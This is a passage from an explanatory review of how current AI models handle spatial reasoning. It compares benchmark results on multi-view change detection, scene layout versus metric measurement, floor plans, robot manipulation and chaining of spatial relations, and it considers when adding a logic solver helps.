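The most favourable evidence comes from the September 2026 comparison in which GPT-6 Astra matched people on flat images. On the tasks Rasheed and colleagues call 3D and multi-view reasoning, it scored 89.6, while people scored 94.1. The other five systems scored between 66.8 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 77.2 (Muse Spark 1.3).

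These scores summarise performance on a broad ability. The multi-view scores probably come from MindCube-Tiny, MMSI-Bench and OmniSpatial, which are among the study's 55 benchmarks. MindCube, for example, tests whether a model can build a scene from a few limited views and imagine it from another position.

Astra did much worse when it had to produce measurements. When it reconstructed a scene's three-dimensional shape from several views, its error was 1.40, about 2.3 times that of a specialised program (0.61). Its error in estimating depth was 0.63, compared with 0.44 for a specialised program.

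### Which picture shows a different room?

A test published a month later gives a very different impression. In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models four views of a computer-generated room. Three views show the same room, and one shows it after a single change, such as a chair that has moved or turned. The model has to pick out the view with the change. It isn't told which object changed or given a view that is known to be unchanged.

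People got 83.3% of the 1,000 questions right. The best of six models, GPT-6 Astra Pro, got 39.7%, and none of the others reached 25%, the score for random guessing. The results varied greatly with the type of change:

| Change | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places | 97% | 92% |
| An object's appearance or identity changes | 97% | 83% |
| The room is mirrored | 95% | 64% |
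| An object disappears | 98% | 61% |
| An object moves | 72% | 27% |
| An object turns | 76% | 7% |

A score of 7% is far below chance, so the model must have favoured the wrong pictures. Cao and colleagues had included distractors, which are views of the unchanged room that look as though something is different. In one question, a basketball is missing from two of the views. One shows the empty spot where the ball should be, while the other doesn't include that part of the room. Only the first contradicts the other views. A model that picks the odd-looking picture will often choose the distractor.

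In an earlier trial with 100 questions, the researchers replaced each distractor with a clear frontal view for four of the six types of change. Astra Pro then got every question about swapped and missing objects right, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. It can therefore detect most of these changes when the comparison is easy, but it has trouble telling a change in the room from a change in the camera's position.

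A test that gave the model information about the cameras supports this explanation. On another set of 100 questions, Astra Pro got 40% right with instructions on how to compare the views, and 61% with the same instructions plus each camera's exact position and settings. The score rose from 20% to 70% for moved objects, but only from 17% to 39% for turned objects. The model had originally got 24% of these questions right, but the researchers chose the set partly based on those answers, so a second attempt would probably have scored higher anyway. That makes 40% the fairer baseline.

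Training on this task also helps, though it is unclear what the model learns. After training on 700 questions with explanations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on rooms it had not seen rose from 22% to 42%. For turned objects it reached 58%, compared with Astra Pro's 7% on the full set. But when the researchers showed the four pictures in four different orders, the trained model got only 12% of questions right in every order. A model that had identified the different room should choose it whatever the order.

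### Three right out of three

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also tests consistency. It has 125 kinds of CAPTCHA, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. A model solves them by clicking and dragging on the screen, and can correct its moves after seeing the result. A program generates new versions of each puzzle, so a model can't succeed by remembering the answer. The stricter measure counts a kind of puzzle as solved only if the model gets all three versions right.

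Twenty-five of the puzzles are about spatial relations, including containment, support, which object hides which, and what another person can see.

| | All puzzles, single try | All puzzles, three out of three | Relations, single try | Relations, three out of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 85% | 97% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 58% | 72% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 46% | 63% | 40% |
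| Gemini 4 Argon | 58% | 32% | 59% | 44% |

Astra's failures on relation puzzles must be concentrated in certain kinds of puzzle, because it gets all three versions right 52% of the time. If it had the same 72% chance on every puzzle, that figure would be 0.72³ = 37%. It reliably solves 13 of the 25 kinds, whereas people solve 23. Ding and colleagues find that most failures of the strongest models come from misreading the screen, even when the screen shows the effect of the model's own last move.

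### Layout is easier than measurement

Wu and colleagues' main test covers whole scenes. A model receives several photographs with a list of objects marked in them, and has to give a three-dimensional box, in metres, for each object. The researchers then calculate two scores. The "structure" score measures whether the objects have the right neighbours, overall arrangement and order along each axis. The "metric" score measures whether they are in the right places relative to the camera and whether the scale is right.

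Suppose a model gets a room exactly right except that everything is twice as far away and twice as big. Its Structure score is perfect. For Metric, the scoring program first finds the factor s that best corrects the scale, here ½, and then applies a penalty:

scale score = 1 − |log s| / log 2

With s = ½, the scale score is 0. The positions and sizes are perfect after the correction, and the three parts count equally, so the Metric score is 67%.

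All 18 models scored higher on Structure than on Metric in rooms, on tabletops and outdoors. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.4 on Structure and 58.7 on Metric, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 68.5 and 36.7. Some of this gap is expected, because exact positions guarantee the right layout but not vice versa, though its size is still informative. In one indoor scene, Qwen3.8-Max scored 75.7 on Structure and 5.3 on Metric, and its objects were an average of 1.8 metres out of place.

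Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests almost nothing but layout. A model looks at about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and draws a floor plan. The score depends mainly on which rooms connect to which, with 0 for a random plan and 1 for a perfect one. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, ties with people at 0.586, well short of a perfect score. Next are Gemini 4 Argon (0.544), Claude Opus 5.5 (0.512) and GPT-6 Astra (0.497). The tie is approximate because the models drew plans for 50 apartments, while the human score comes from only 12 of them.

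The scoring ignores rotation and mirroring, so a plan gets full marks even if it swaps left and right throughout the apartment. Such a plan would be enough for Forbus's robot with empty hands, which needs only the connections between rooms, but it wouldn't help someone following the instruction "the bathroom is on the left".

Models do best at the scale of a city when separate programs make the measurements. *Perception Test 2026* (Kitashov, Carreira and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with questions about videos of people walking up to a kilometre through a city. The questions cover compass directions, the straight-line distance from start to finish, and which map shows the route. Each question has five options, so guessing gets 20%. Qwen3.8-Max got 60.4% without geometry programs. The best entry got 90.5% by combining Gemini models with programs that reconstruct the scene in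 three dimensions and estimate its scale from the sizes of known objects. Its team had an unlimited budget and developed the strategy partly on a tenth of the test questions, without their answers. Its approach of measuring first and answering afterwards is close to what Forbus and colleagues recommended in 1991.

### Why the tests disagree

GPT-6 Astra performs nearly as well as people in one comparison, but its Pro version has less than half their accuracy in another from the following month. The two tests require different amounts of precision. A rough idea of the layout is usually enough to choose between "left" and "right" from the far side of a room. It is little help in *Same Space or Not* when a chair has turned by 45 degrees, because all four pictures may fit it equally well. The model then needs to know the camera's position fairly accurately to work out how the chair should look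 from there.

The benchmarks' designers also chose their questions differently. Cao and colleagues developed their distractors after studying the errors of five earlier models, so the questions target a known weakness. People scored 83.3%, so the questions are answerable, but a model's score on them doesn't indicate how often it would go wrong in an ordinary room. Averages over general benchmarks, by contrast, can hide a specific weakness among many easier questions. *TuringSpace*'s stricter measure gives no credit for solving only two of a puzzle's three versions, which lowers the models' scores more than people's.

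On this evidence, the best systems have reached the fourth rung for rough layout but not for changes in an object's position or orientation. They can often work out which object is where from several views, and Astra Pro detects swapped objects almost as well as people do. The weakness on turned objects affects relations in the landmark's own frame, such as "at the chair's left", which depend on which way the landmark faces. A model that fails to detect that the chair has turned will sometimes put the chair's left on the wrong side.

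These results may soon be out of date. When *Blueprint-Bench 2* came out in May 2026, GPT-5.5 was among the leaders with a score of 0.362, and the best score has since risen by more than half. This improvement fits the prediction that gaps on the fourth rung will shrink as training grows, although the newer models may also reason for longer, and Andon Labs lets them keep notes from one apartment to the next. None of the tests includes the models that the main companies released in November 2026.

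### Is "near" harder than "left of"?

Since layout is easier for models than measurement, one might expect "near" to be harder for them than "left of". Wu and colleagues' separate questions allow a rough comparison. The tasks have different numbers of options, so the table adjusts each score for guessing:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

An adjusted score of 0% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect. For depth in metres, "chance" is the score a model would get by giving the same depth every time.

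| Model | Direction, from the first camera | Nearest of four objects | Ranking three distances | Depth in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 65% | 54% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 43% | 49% | 45% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 54% | 58% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 46% | 45% | −2% |

All four models do at least as well at comparing distances as at judging directions. The direction questions are harder than a simple choice between left and right, because they have eight options, including "front-left" and "back-left". Even so, these results show no sign that comparing distances is a particular weakness. The models' weak results are in the last column, where they have to estimate a distance in metres.

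Whether that affects "near" depends on how the word is used. Kelleher and Costello's formula uses only relative distances, so a model that doubles every distance would still get the same score for "near". Such a model could use "the cup near the lamp" correctly and still be wrong about whether the cup is within a metre of the lamp. Models are therefore clearly weaker on "near" than on "left of" only when "near" means a measured distance. These tests don't check whether people would call the objects "near" each other, so they don't show how well the models' use of the word would match people's.

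### Drawing a cup under a spoon

A model can also show that it grasps a relation by drawing it. Early image generators were poor at this. They usually drew the right objects, but a prompt such as "a cup under a spoon" could easily produce a spoon in a cup, which is much more common. In 2022 Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman showed people images that DALL-E 2, then a leading generator, had made from simple prompts about relations. People judged that only about 22% of the images matched the prompts.

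Current systems do far better on general tests of whether an image matches its prompt. Rasheed and colleagues used GenEval 2, whose prompts combine several requirements. They had each language model write instructions for an image generator, which drew the picture. The score was 96.2 with GPT-6 Astra, 92.4 with Muse Spark and 92.1 with Qwen, but only 67.4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores also cover requirements other than spatial relations. A system that regularly got any common requirement wrong would struggle to score 96.2, but the overall score doesn't show how the systems handle an unusual arrangement such as a cup under a spoon.

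*Show, Don't Tell* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image generators can answer spatial questions about an existing picture by drawing, which is a different skill from drawing a scene from a description. In its benchmark, SpatialGen-Bench, the generator answered each question by marking an object, shading the picture by depth or drawing a path. In most cases, a fixed program then converted the drawing into an answer. Other models answered the same 470 questions in words.

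People scored 88%, the best model that answered in words (GPT-5.4) scored 61%, and the best image generator (GPT Image 2) scored 54%. On average, the image generators beat the text models by 19 points on depth and by 7 on judging relations. The two approaches also succeeded on different questions, with GPT Image 2 solving 37% of those that GPT-5.4 got wrong. The widest gap between people and the best machine was 51 points, on questions about another perspective. In 88% of the image generators' failures, the drawing gave a clear but wrong answer, so bad drawing was not the main problem. These models predate GPT-6, so the gap may be smaller now.

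### Putting the block in the box

A robot has to bring about spatial relations as well as judge them. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four general-purpose models direct simulated robots. At each step, the model receives camera images, can request readings from an imperfect depth sensor, and chooses where the arm should go and what the gripper should do. Another program converts these choices into joint movements. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for incomplete tasks.

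| What the robot has to do | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object by its relative position | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Place an object by relative position | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Put a block in a box | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Stack blocks | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Stack bowls | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

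The tasks in the last two rows require similar relations, but all four models fail completely with bowls. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models repeatedly failing to grip the bowl's rim, so the scores don't show that the models misunderstand stacking. On a wider range of handling tasks, such as pouring and scooping, the four models scored between 0.39 and 0.47. The robot-control models at the top of the same leaderboard scored between 0.63 and 0.66.

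Other tasks show the same difficulty with precision as the reconstruction test. Astra could fit a round block into a matching hole, but it couldn't line up a network cable with its socket or a phone with its charger. On a real robot, it stacked blocks without a depth sensor but needed one to fold a towel. It is also slow. In simulation, with the full set of tools, it averaged 32.5 minutes per task on ten simple tasks, such as picking up a block of a given colour.

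Wu and colleagues tested whether inaccurate measurements also explain failures to find a way through a room. Astra had to plan a whole path from photographs, without seeing the results of any move. It reached the target without a collision in 22.5% of cases, in 35.5% when it first made its own map of the objects, and in 97.1% when it had a correct map. Astra can therefore plan a clear path almost every time if it knows where the objects are.

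Feedback can make up for some of the inaccuracy. A robot that can look again after each step doesn't need to estimate from the start that the sofa is 1.8 metres away, as long as it can detect when it is getting too near. Rasheed and colleagues found that Astra reached its target in 78% of cases in a simulated home where it received a new image as it moved. The rooms and rules differ from those in Wu and colleagues' test, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

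## Whether networks can chain relations, and what a logic solver adds

If someone tells a robot that the key is in the purse and the purse is in the bag, the robot can combine the two facts to infer that the key is in the bag, without having seen it there. Chaining relations like this is the fifth rung of the ladder, where a logical calculus has its clearest advantage.

Each question in the basic test gives the relation of A to B and of B to C, and the model has to list every relation that could hold between A and C. Leaving out a possible relation or including an impossible one is a mistake. For RCC-8, the composition table described earlier contains all the right answers.

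### Rebuilding the RCC-8 table

*Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2024) gave this test to six language models of the time. Cohn and Blackwell described the eight relations in English and asked about each of the 49 compositions that don't involve "equal" 30 times, because the answers varied. An answer's score was the number of relations it shared with the right answer, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the right answer is {DC, EC} and the model gives {DC, PO}, the score is 1/3.

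A model might do well by remembering the published table, so in a second version the researchers removed the mention of RCC-8 and replaced the names with invented words, such as "narkil" for EC and "quonty" for PO. They also tested whether models, when asked for a single relation, would choose the one people prefer. For this they used an experiment by Ragni and colleagues with 20 German and 20 Mongolian speakers. The table shows the models with the best and worst overall scores.

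| Task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible relations | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| The same, with invented names | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| People's preferred relation | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| The same, with invented names | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Claude gave exactly the right list in 35% of its answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 3%. Both did worse with invented names, so some of their success probably came from familiarity with RCC-8. Claude's usual answer matched the relation people preferred in 21 of 37 cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's did in 18. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's usual answer was an impossible relation in 17 cases, compared with two for Claude.

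One of the compositions that Claude got wrong was NTPP followed by NTPPi. This is the earlier case of a key and a coin strictly inside the same drawer, where all eight relations between the key and the coin are possible. Claude's most common answer was NTPP alone, which would put the key strictly inside the coin and scores 1/8. It may have overlooked the "i" and reasoned as if the drawer were inside the coin. Cohn and Blackwell found that the models tended to avoid the inverse relations. With invented names, Claude usually gave seven of the eight relations, leaving out only "disconnected", although a key and a coin in a drawer are often apart.

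### Puzzles with more steps

*StepGame* (Shi, Zhang and Lipani, 2022) tests longer chains of relations. Each puzzle is a short story about where objects are, followed by a question about two of them that takes between one and ten steps to answer. Some stories also contain irrelevant sentences.

StepGame places objects on a grid, and *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (2024) points out that every puzzle has a single solution. If a lamp is north-east of a cup and a book is south of the lamp, the directions alone allow the book to be north-east, east or south-east of the cup. In StepGame, each direction word also fixes a distance, so the book has to be directly east. Solving the puzzle is therefore closer to adding coordinates than to composition, which involves working out which positions a description allows.

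The original test also contained errors. Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that 14 of its 214 sentence patterns didn't match the relation they were supposed to express. These patterns affected 8% of one-step puzzles and 54% of ten-step ones, so even a model that reasoned perfectly would have scored lower on longer puzzles. On the corrected test, GPT-4's accuracy still fell with length, from 100% on one-step puzzles to 70% on two-step, 40% on five-step and 25% on ten-step ones.

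Much of GPT-4's difficulty seems to have been in organising the steps. When it was prompted to follow the links one at a time and calculate coordinates, its score on ten-step puzzles rose to 65%. When it first searched for a chain of links between the two objects, its score rose to 95%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 puzzles of each length, but the improvement is too large to be due to luck.

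### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Minsky's general claim that networks reason poorly no longer stands. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that AI systems proved major open conjectures in 2026, including the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. Whether networks also reason well about chains of spatial relations depends on how long and complex the chains are.

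At least one network can do single compositions in RCC-8 almost without error. *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) tested 32 models on nine calculi and counted an answer as right only if it was exactly right. GPT-5, the best model on RCC-8, got 191 of 192 composition questions right over three runs, though some of these were easy questions involving "equal". Its other 13 errors were on questions about which relation could come next if the regions gradually moved or changed shape. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every question about compass directions right.

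Memory of the published table can't fully explain such results. When the researchers swapped the names of the RCC-8 relations, so that "EQ" meant touching and "EC" meant equal, the reasoning model o1 still got 80% of the RCC-8 questions right, so it must have used the definitions in the prompt. But its score fell to 53% when text diagrams and invented names replaced the descriptions.

GPT-5.2 did worse on RCC-22, which is RCC-23 (the version that can describe flowers in a vase) with one relation removed. It got 78% of the questions right, but it got only 67% of them right in all three runs. RCC-22 is less widely documented, and the hollows and dents it describes may also be harder to reason about in words. The number of relations doesn't explain the lower score, because the same model scored about 98% on a calculus of time intervals with 25 relations.

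Models can have trouble with everyday wording even when they can follow the formal rules. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) asked 28 models questions about compass directions, set in short scenarios. None, including the newer reasoning models, was reliable on all of the questions. The study came out in July 2025, before GPT-5.

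Some problems also require a model to combine several chains. Suppose that, seen from above, a phone is strictly inside a box that is partly in a patch of sunlight. Like the key in the earlier example, the phone could be in the light, out of it or partly in it. Now suppose that the phone's screen, which doesn't touch the phone's edges, is also partly in the sunlight. From the screen's position alone, the phone could be partly in the sunlight or could contain the whole patch. The phone must therefore be partly in the sunlight, since only that relation is consistent with both chains.

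*Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert, 2025) tested models on problems like this in RCC-8. The prompt included the composition table, so the models didn't have to remember it. The reasoning model o3-mini got 90% right with one chain of nine steps, 48% with two such chains and 30% with three, while guessing would get 12.5%. Specialised systems that combine networks with rule-like structure were nearly perfect on these problems, even though they had to learn the table from examples. So a network can learn the rules and apply them systematically, but giving a general language model the rules may not be enough for it to do the same.

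Long chains are also still a problem. *DecompSR* (McPheat, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) extended StepGame's idea to 100 steps, all of them necessary. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at ten steps but much worse at 50, and were close to guessing at 100. Weaker models struggled at much shorter lengths. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a multimodal model scored 32% on five-step StepGame puzzles and 19% on nine-step ones.

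None of these studies includes scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. A system that can prove an open conjecture can probably follow ten steps on a grid, and perhaps 100, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

### From sentences to facts to an answer

The hybrid position is that a network should do the reading and a logic solver should do the reasoning. The network turns the text into relations, and the solver, a program that applies fixed rules, works out what follows. Here is a puzzle made from sentence patterns in StepGame:

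*The lamp is directly north-east of the cup. The book is at the lamp's 6 o'clock. If the book is the centre of a clock face, the key is located between 2 and 3. Where is the key relative to the cup?*

1. The language model translates the sentences into facts: up_right(lamp, cup), below(book, lamp) and up_right(key, book). It turns the question into query(key, cup).
2. The solver puts the cup at (0, 0) and adds a fixed step for each fact. "Up-right" adds (1, 1), so the lamp is at (1, 1). "Below" adds (0, −1), so the book is at (1, 0). The last fact puts the key at (2, 1).
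3. The key is further right and higher than the cup, so the answer is "upper right".

This division of labour worked very well on the corrected StepGame. Li and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3 got only 22% of ten-step puzzles right by itself. With a solver, it made two errors in 1,000 puzzles of all lengths, both in translation. In one, GPT-3 translated "between 2 and 3" on the clock face as "right" instead of "upper right".

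In the puzzle above, that mistake would put the key at (2, 0), and the solver would validly infer the wrong answer, "right".

Translation errors add up as the story gets longer. The table compares how two models from *DecompSR* do when they solve the puzzles themselves and when they translate each puzzle for a solver. The figures with a solver are rounded to the nearest 10%.

| Steps | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with solver | o4-mini alone | o4-mini with solver |
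|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 21% | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| 20 | 15% | 80% | 36% | 80% |
| 50 | 18% | 60% | 17% | 70% |
| 100 | 15% | 20% | 7% | 50% |

The gains are probably slightly understated, because half of the puzzles in the solver experiment contained irrelevant sentences. With a perfect translation, the solver got every puzzle right at every length, so all remaining errors came from the language models.

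A very small error rate can cause this decline. If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability 0.993, independently of the others, it gets all 50 sentences right 70% of the time and all 100 right 50% of the time, which matches o4-mini's scores. To get 95% of the 100-step puzzles right, it could mistranslate only about one sentence in 2,000.

Some translation errors are easier to notice than others. McPheat and colleagues found that smaller models more often made errors in the solver's notation, which stop the program from running. Larger models more often wrote facts that were well-formed but false. Sometimes the solver then returned no answer or several incompatible ones, which reveals a problem, but it could also return a single wrong answer that looked no different from a right one.

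### Chains of relations in pictures

With pictures, the facts are harder to get. Kamali, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *SATURN*, tried to avoid turning uncertain measurements into definite symbols too early. Their system works like this:

1. Networks find the objects in one or more pictures and estimate where each one is in three dimensions and which way it faces.
2. The system calculates the target's position relative to the landmark, as seen in the chosen frame of reference: Δ = Rᵀ(x_target − x_landmark). The matrix R records which way the viewer or object that defines the frame is facing.
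3. It converts this into a score between 0 and 1, S = σ((h(Δ) − m) / τ). For "left", h measures how far Δ points to the left, m sets how far is enough, and τ sets how gradually the score changes. The function σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1.
4. A language model writes a short program that combines the scores. For "and", the program takes the lower of the two.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put a cup on "the desk on your left and in front of me", and there are two desks. The first scores 0.9 for being on the robot's left and 0.48 for being in front of the speaker. The second scores 0.2 and 0.95. A system requiring at least 0.5 for each relation would reject both desks. SATURN would compare each desk's lower score, 0.48 and 0.2, and choose the first desk. It uses learning for vision, graded formulas to score how well each relation holds, and a program to combine the relations.

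SATURN got 78% right on MindCube, the benchmark about imagining a scene from another position, 14 percentage points more than the best competing method. On Kamali and colleagues' own benchmark, it also lost the least accuracy as the chains grew longer. But taking the lowest score as the score for the whole chain can make a long chain look too certain. Ten relations that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together. If those scores were independent probabilities, the chance that all ten relations hold would be 35%.

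Researchers disagree about whether chaining relations is the main difficulty in answering questions about pictures. *SpatialChain* (2026) tested models on 385 questions about a single relation and 509 that combined several. Models were on average about two percentage points more accurate on the combined questions, and the paper concludes that the main difficulty is perceiving each relation. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) trained four models using the results of spatial queries as a reward. All four improved, but they still did worse as questions went from one step to three.

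The two findings are compatible. *SpatialChain* sorted its questions by length afterwards, so the longer ones may have involved relations that were easier to see. If perception is poor, adding a step may make little visible difference, even though each step is another chance to make a mistake. *MultihopSpatial* (2026) reports that an error in one intermediate cue can easily lead to a wrong final answer, and that models also lose track of earlier conditions on three-step questions.

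### When a solver is still worth adding

For one or two steps in a well-known calculus, a solver no longer adds much accuracy to the best models, but it is still cheaper and more consistent. A full run of *QSTRBench* with GPT-5.2 at its higher reasoning setting cost about $77, or four cents a question, and some answers changed from one run to the next. However, a solver can't parse ordinary sentences, so answering questions in plain English also requires a language model.

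A solver is most useful when a description is long, when several chains constrain the same relation, or when someone needs a guarantee that the conclusion follows from the facts. Current models can write and run such a program themselves. For these problems, this seems better than having the model reason through every step in words, at least until someone shows that the newest models can handle long chains reliably.

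A solver is least useful when the model can't identify the relations reliably. It can detect a wrong fact only if other facts contradict it, and in a simple chain that uses each fact once, no other fact does. A second photograph or description of the same scene may therefore help more than a better solver.
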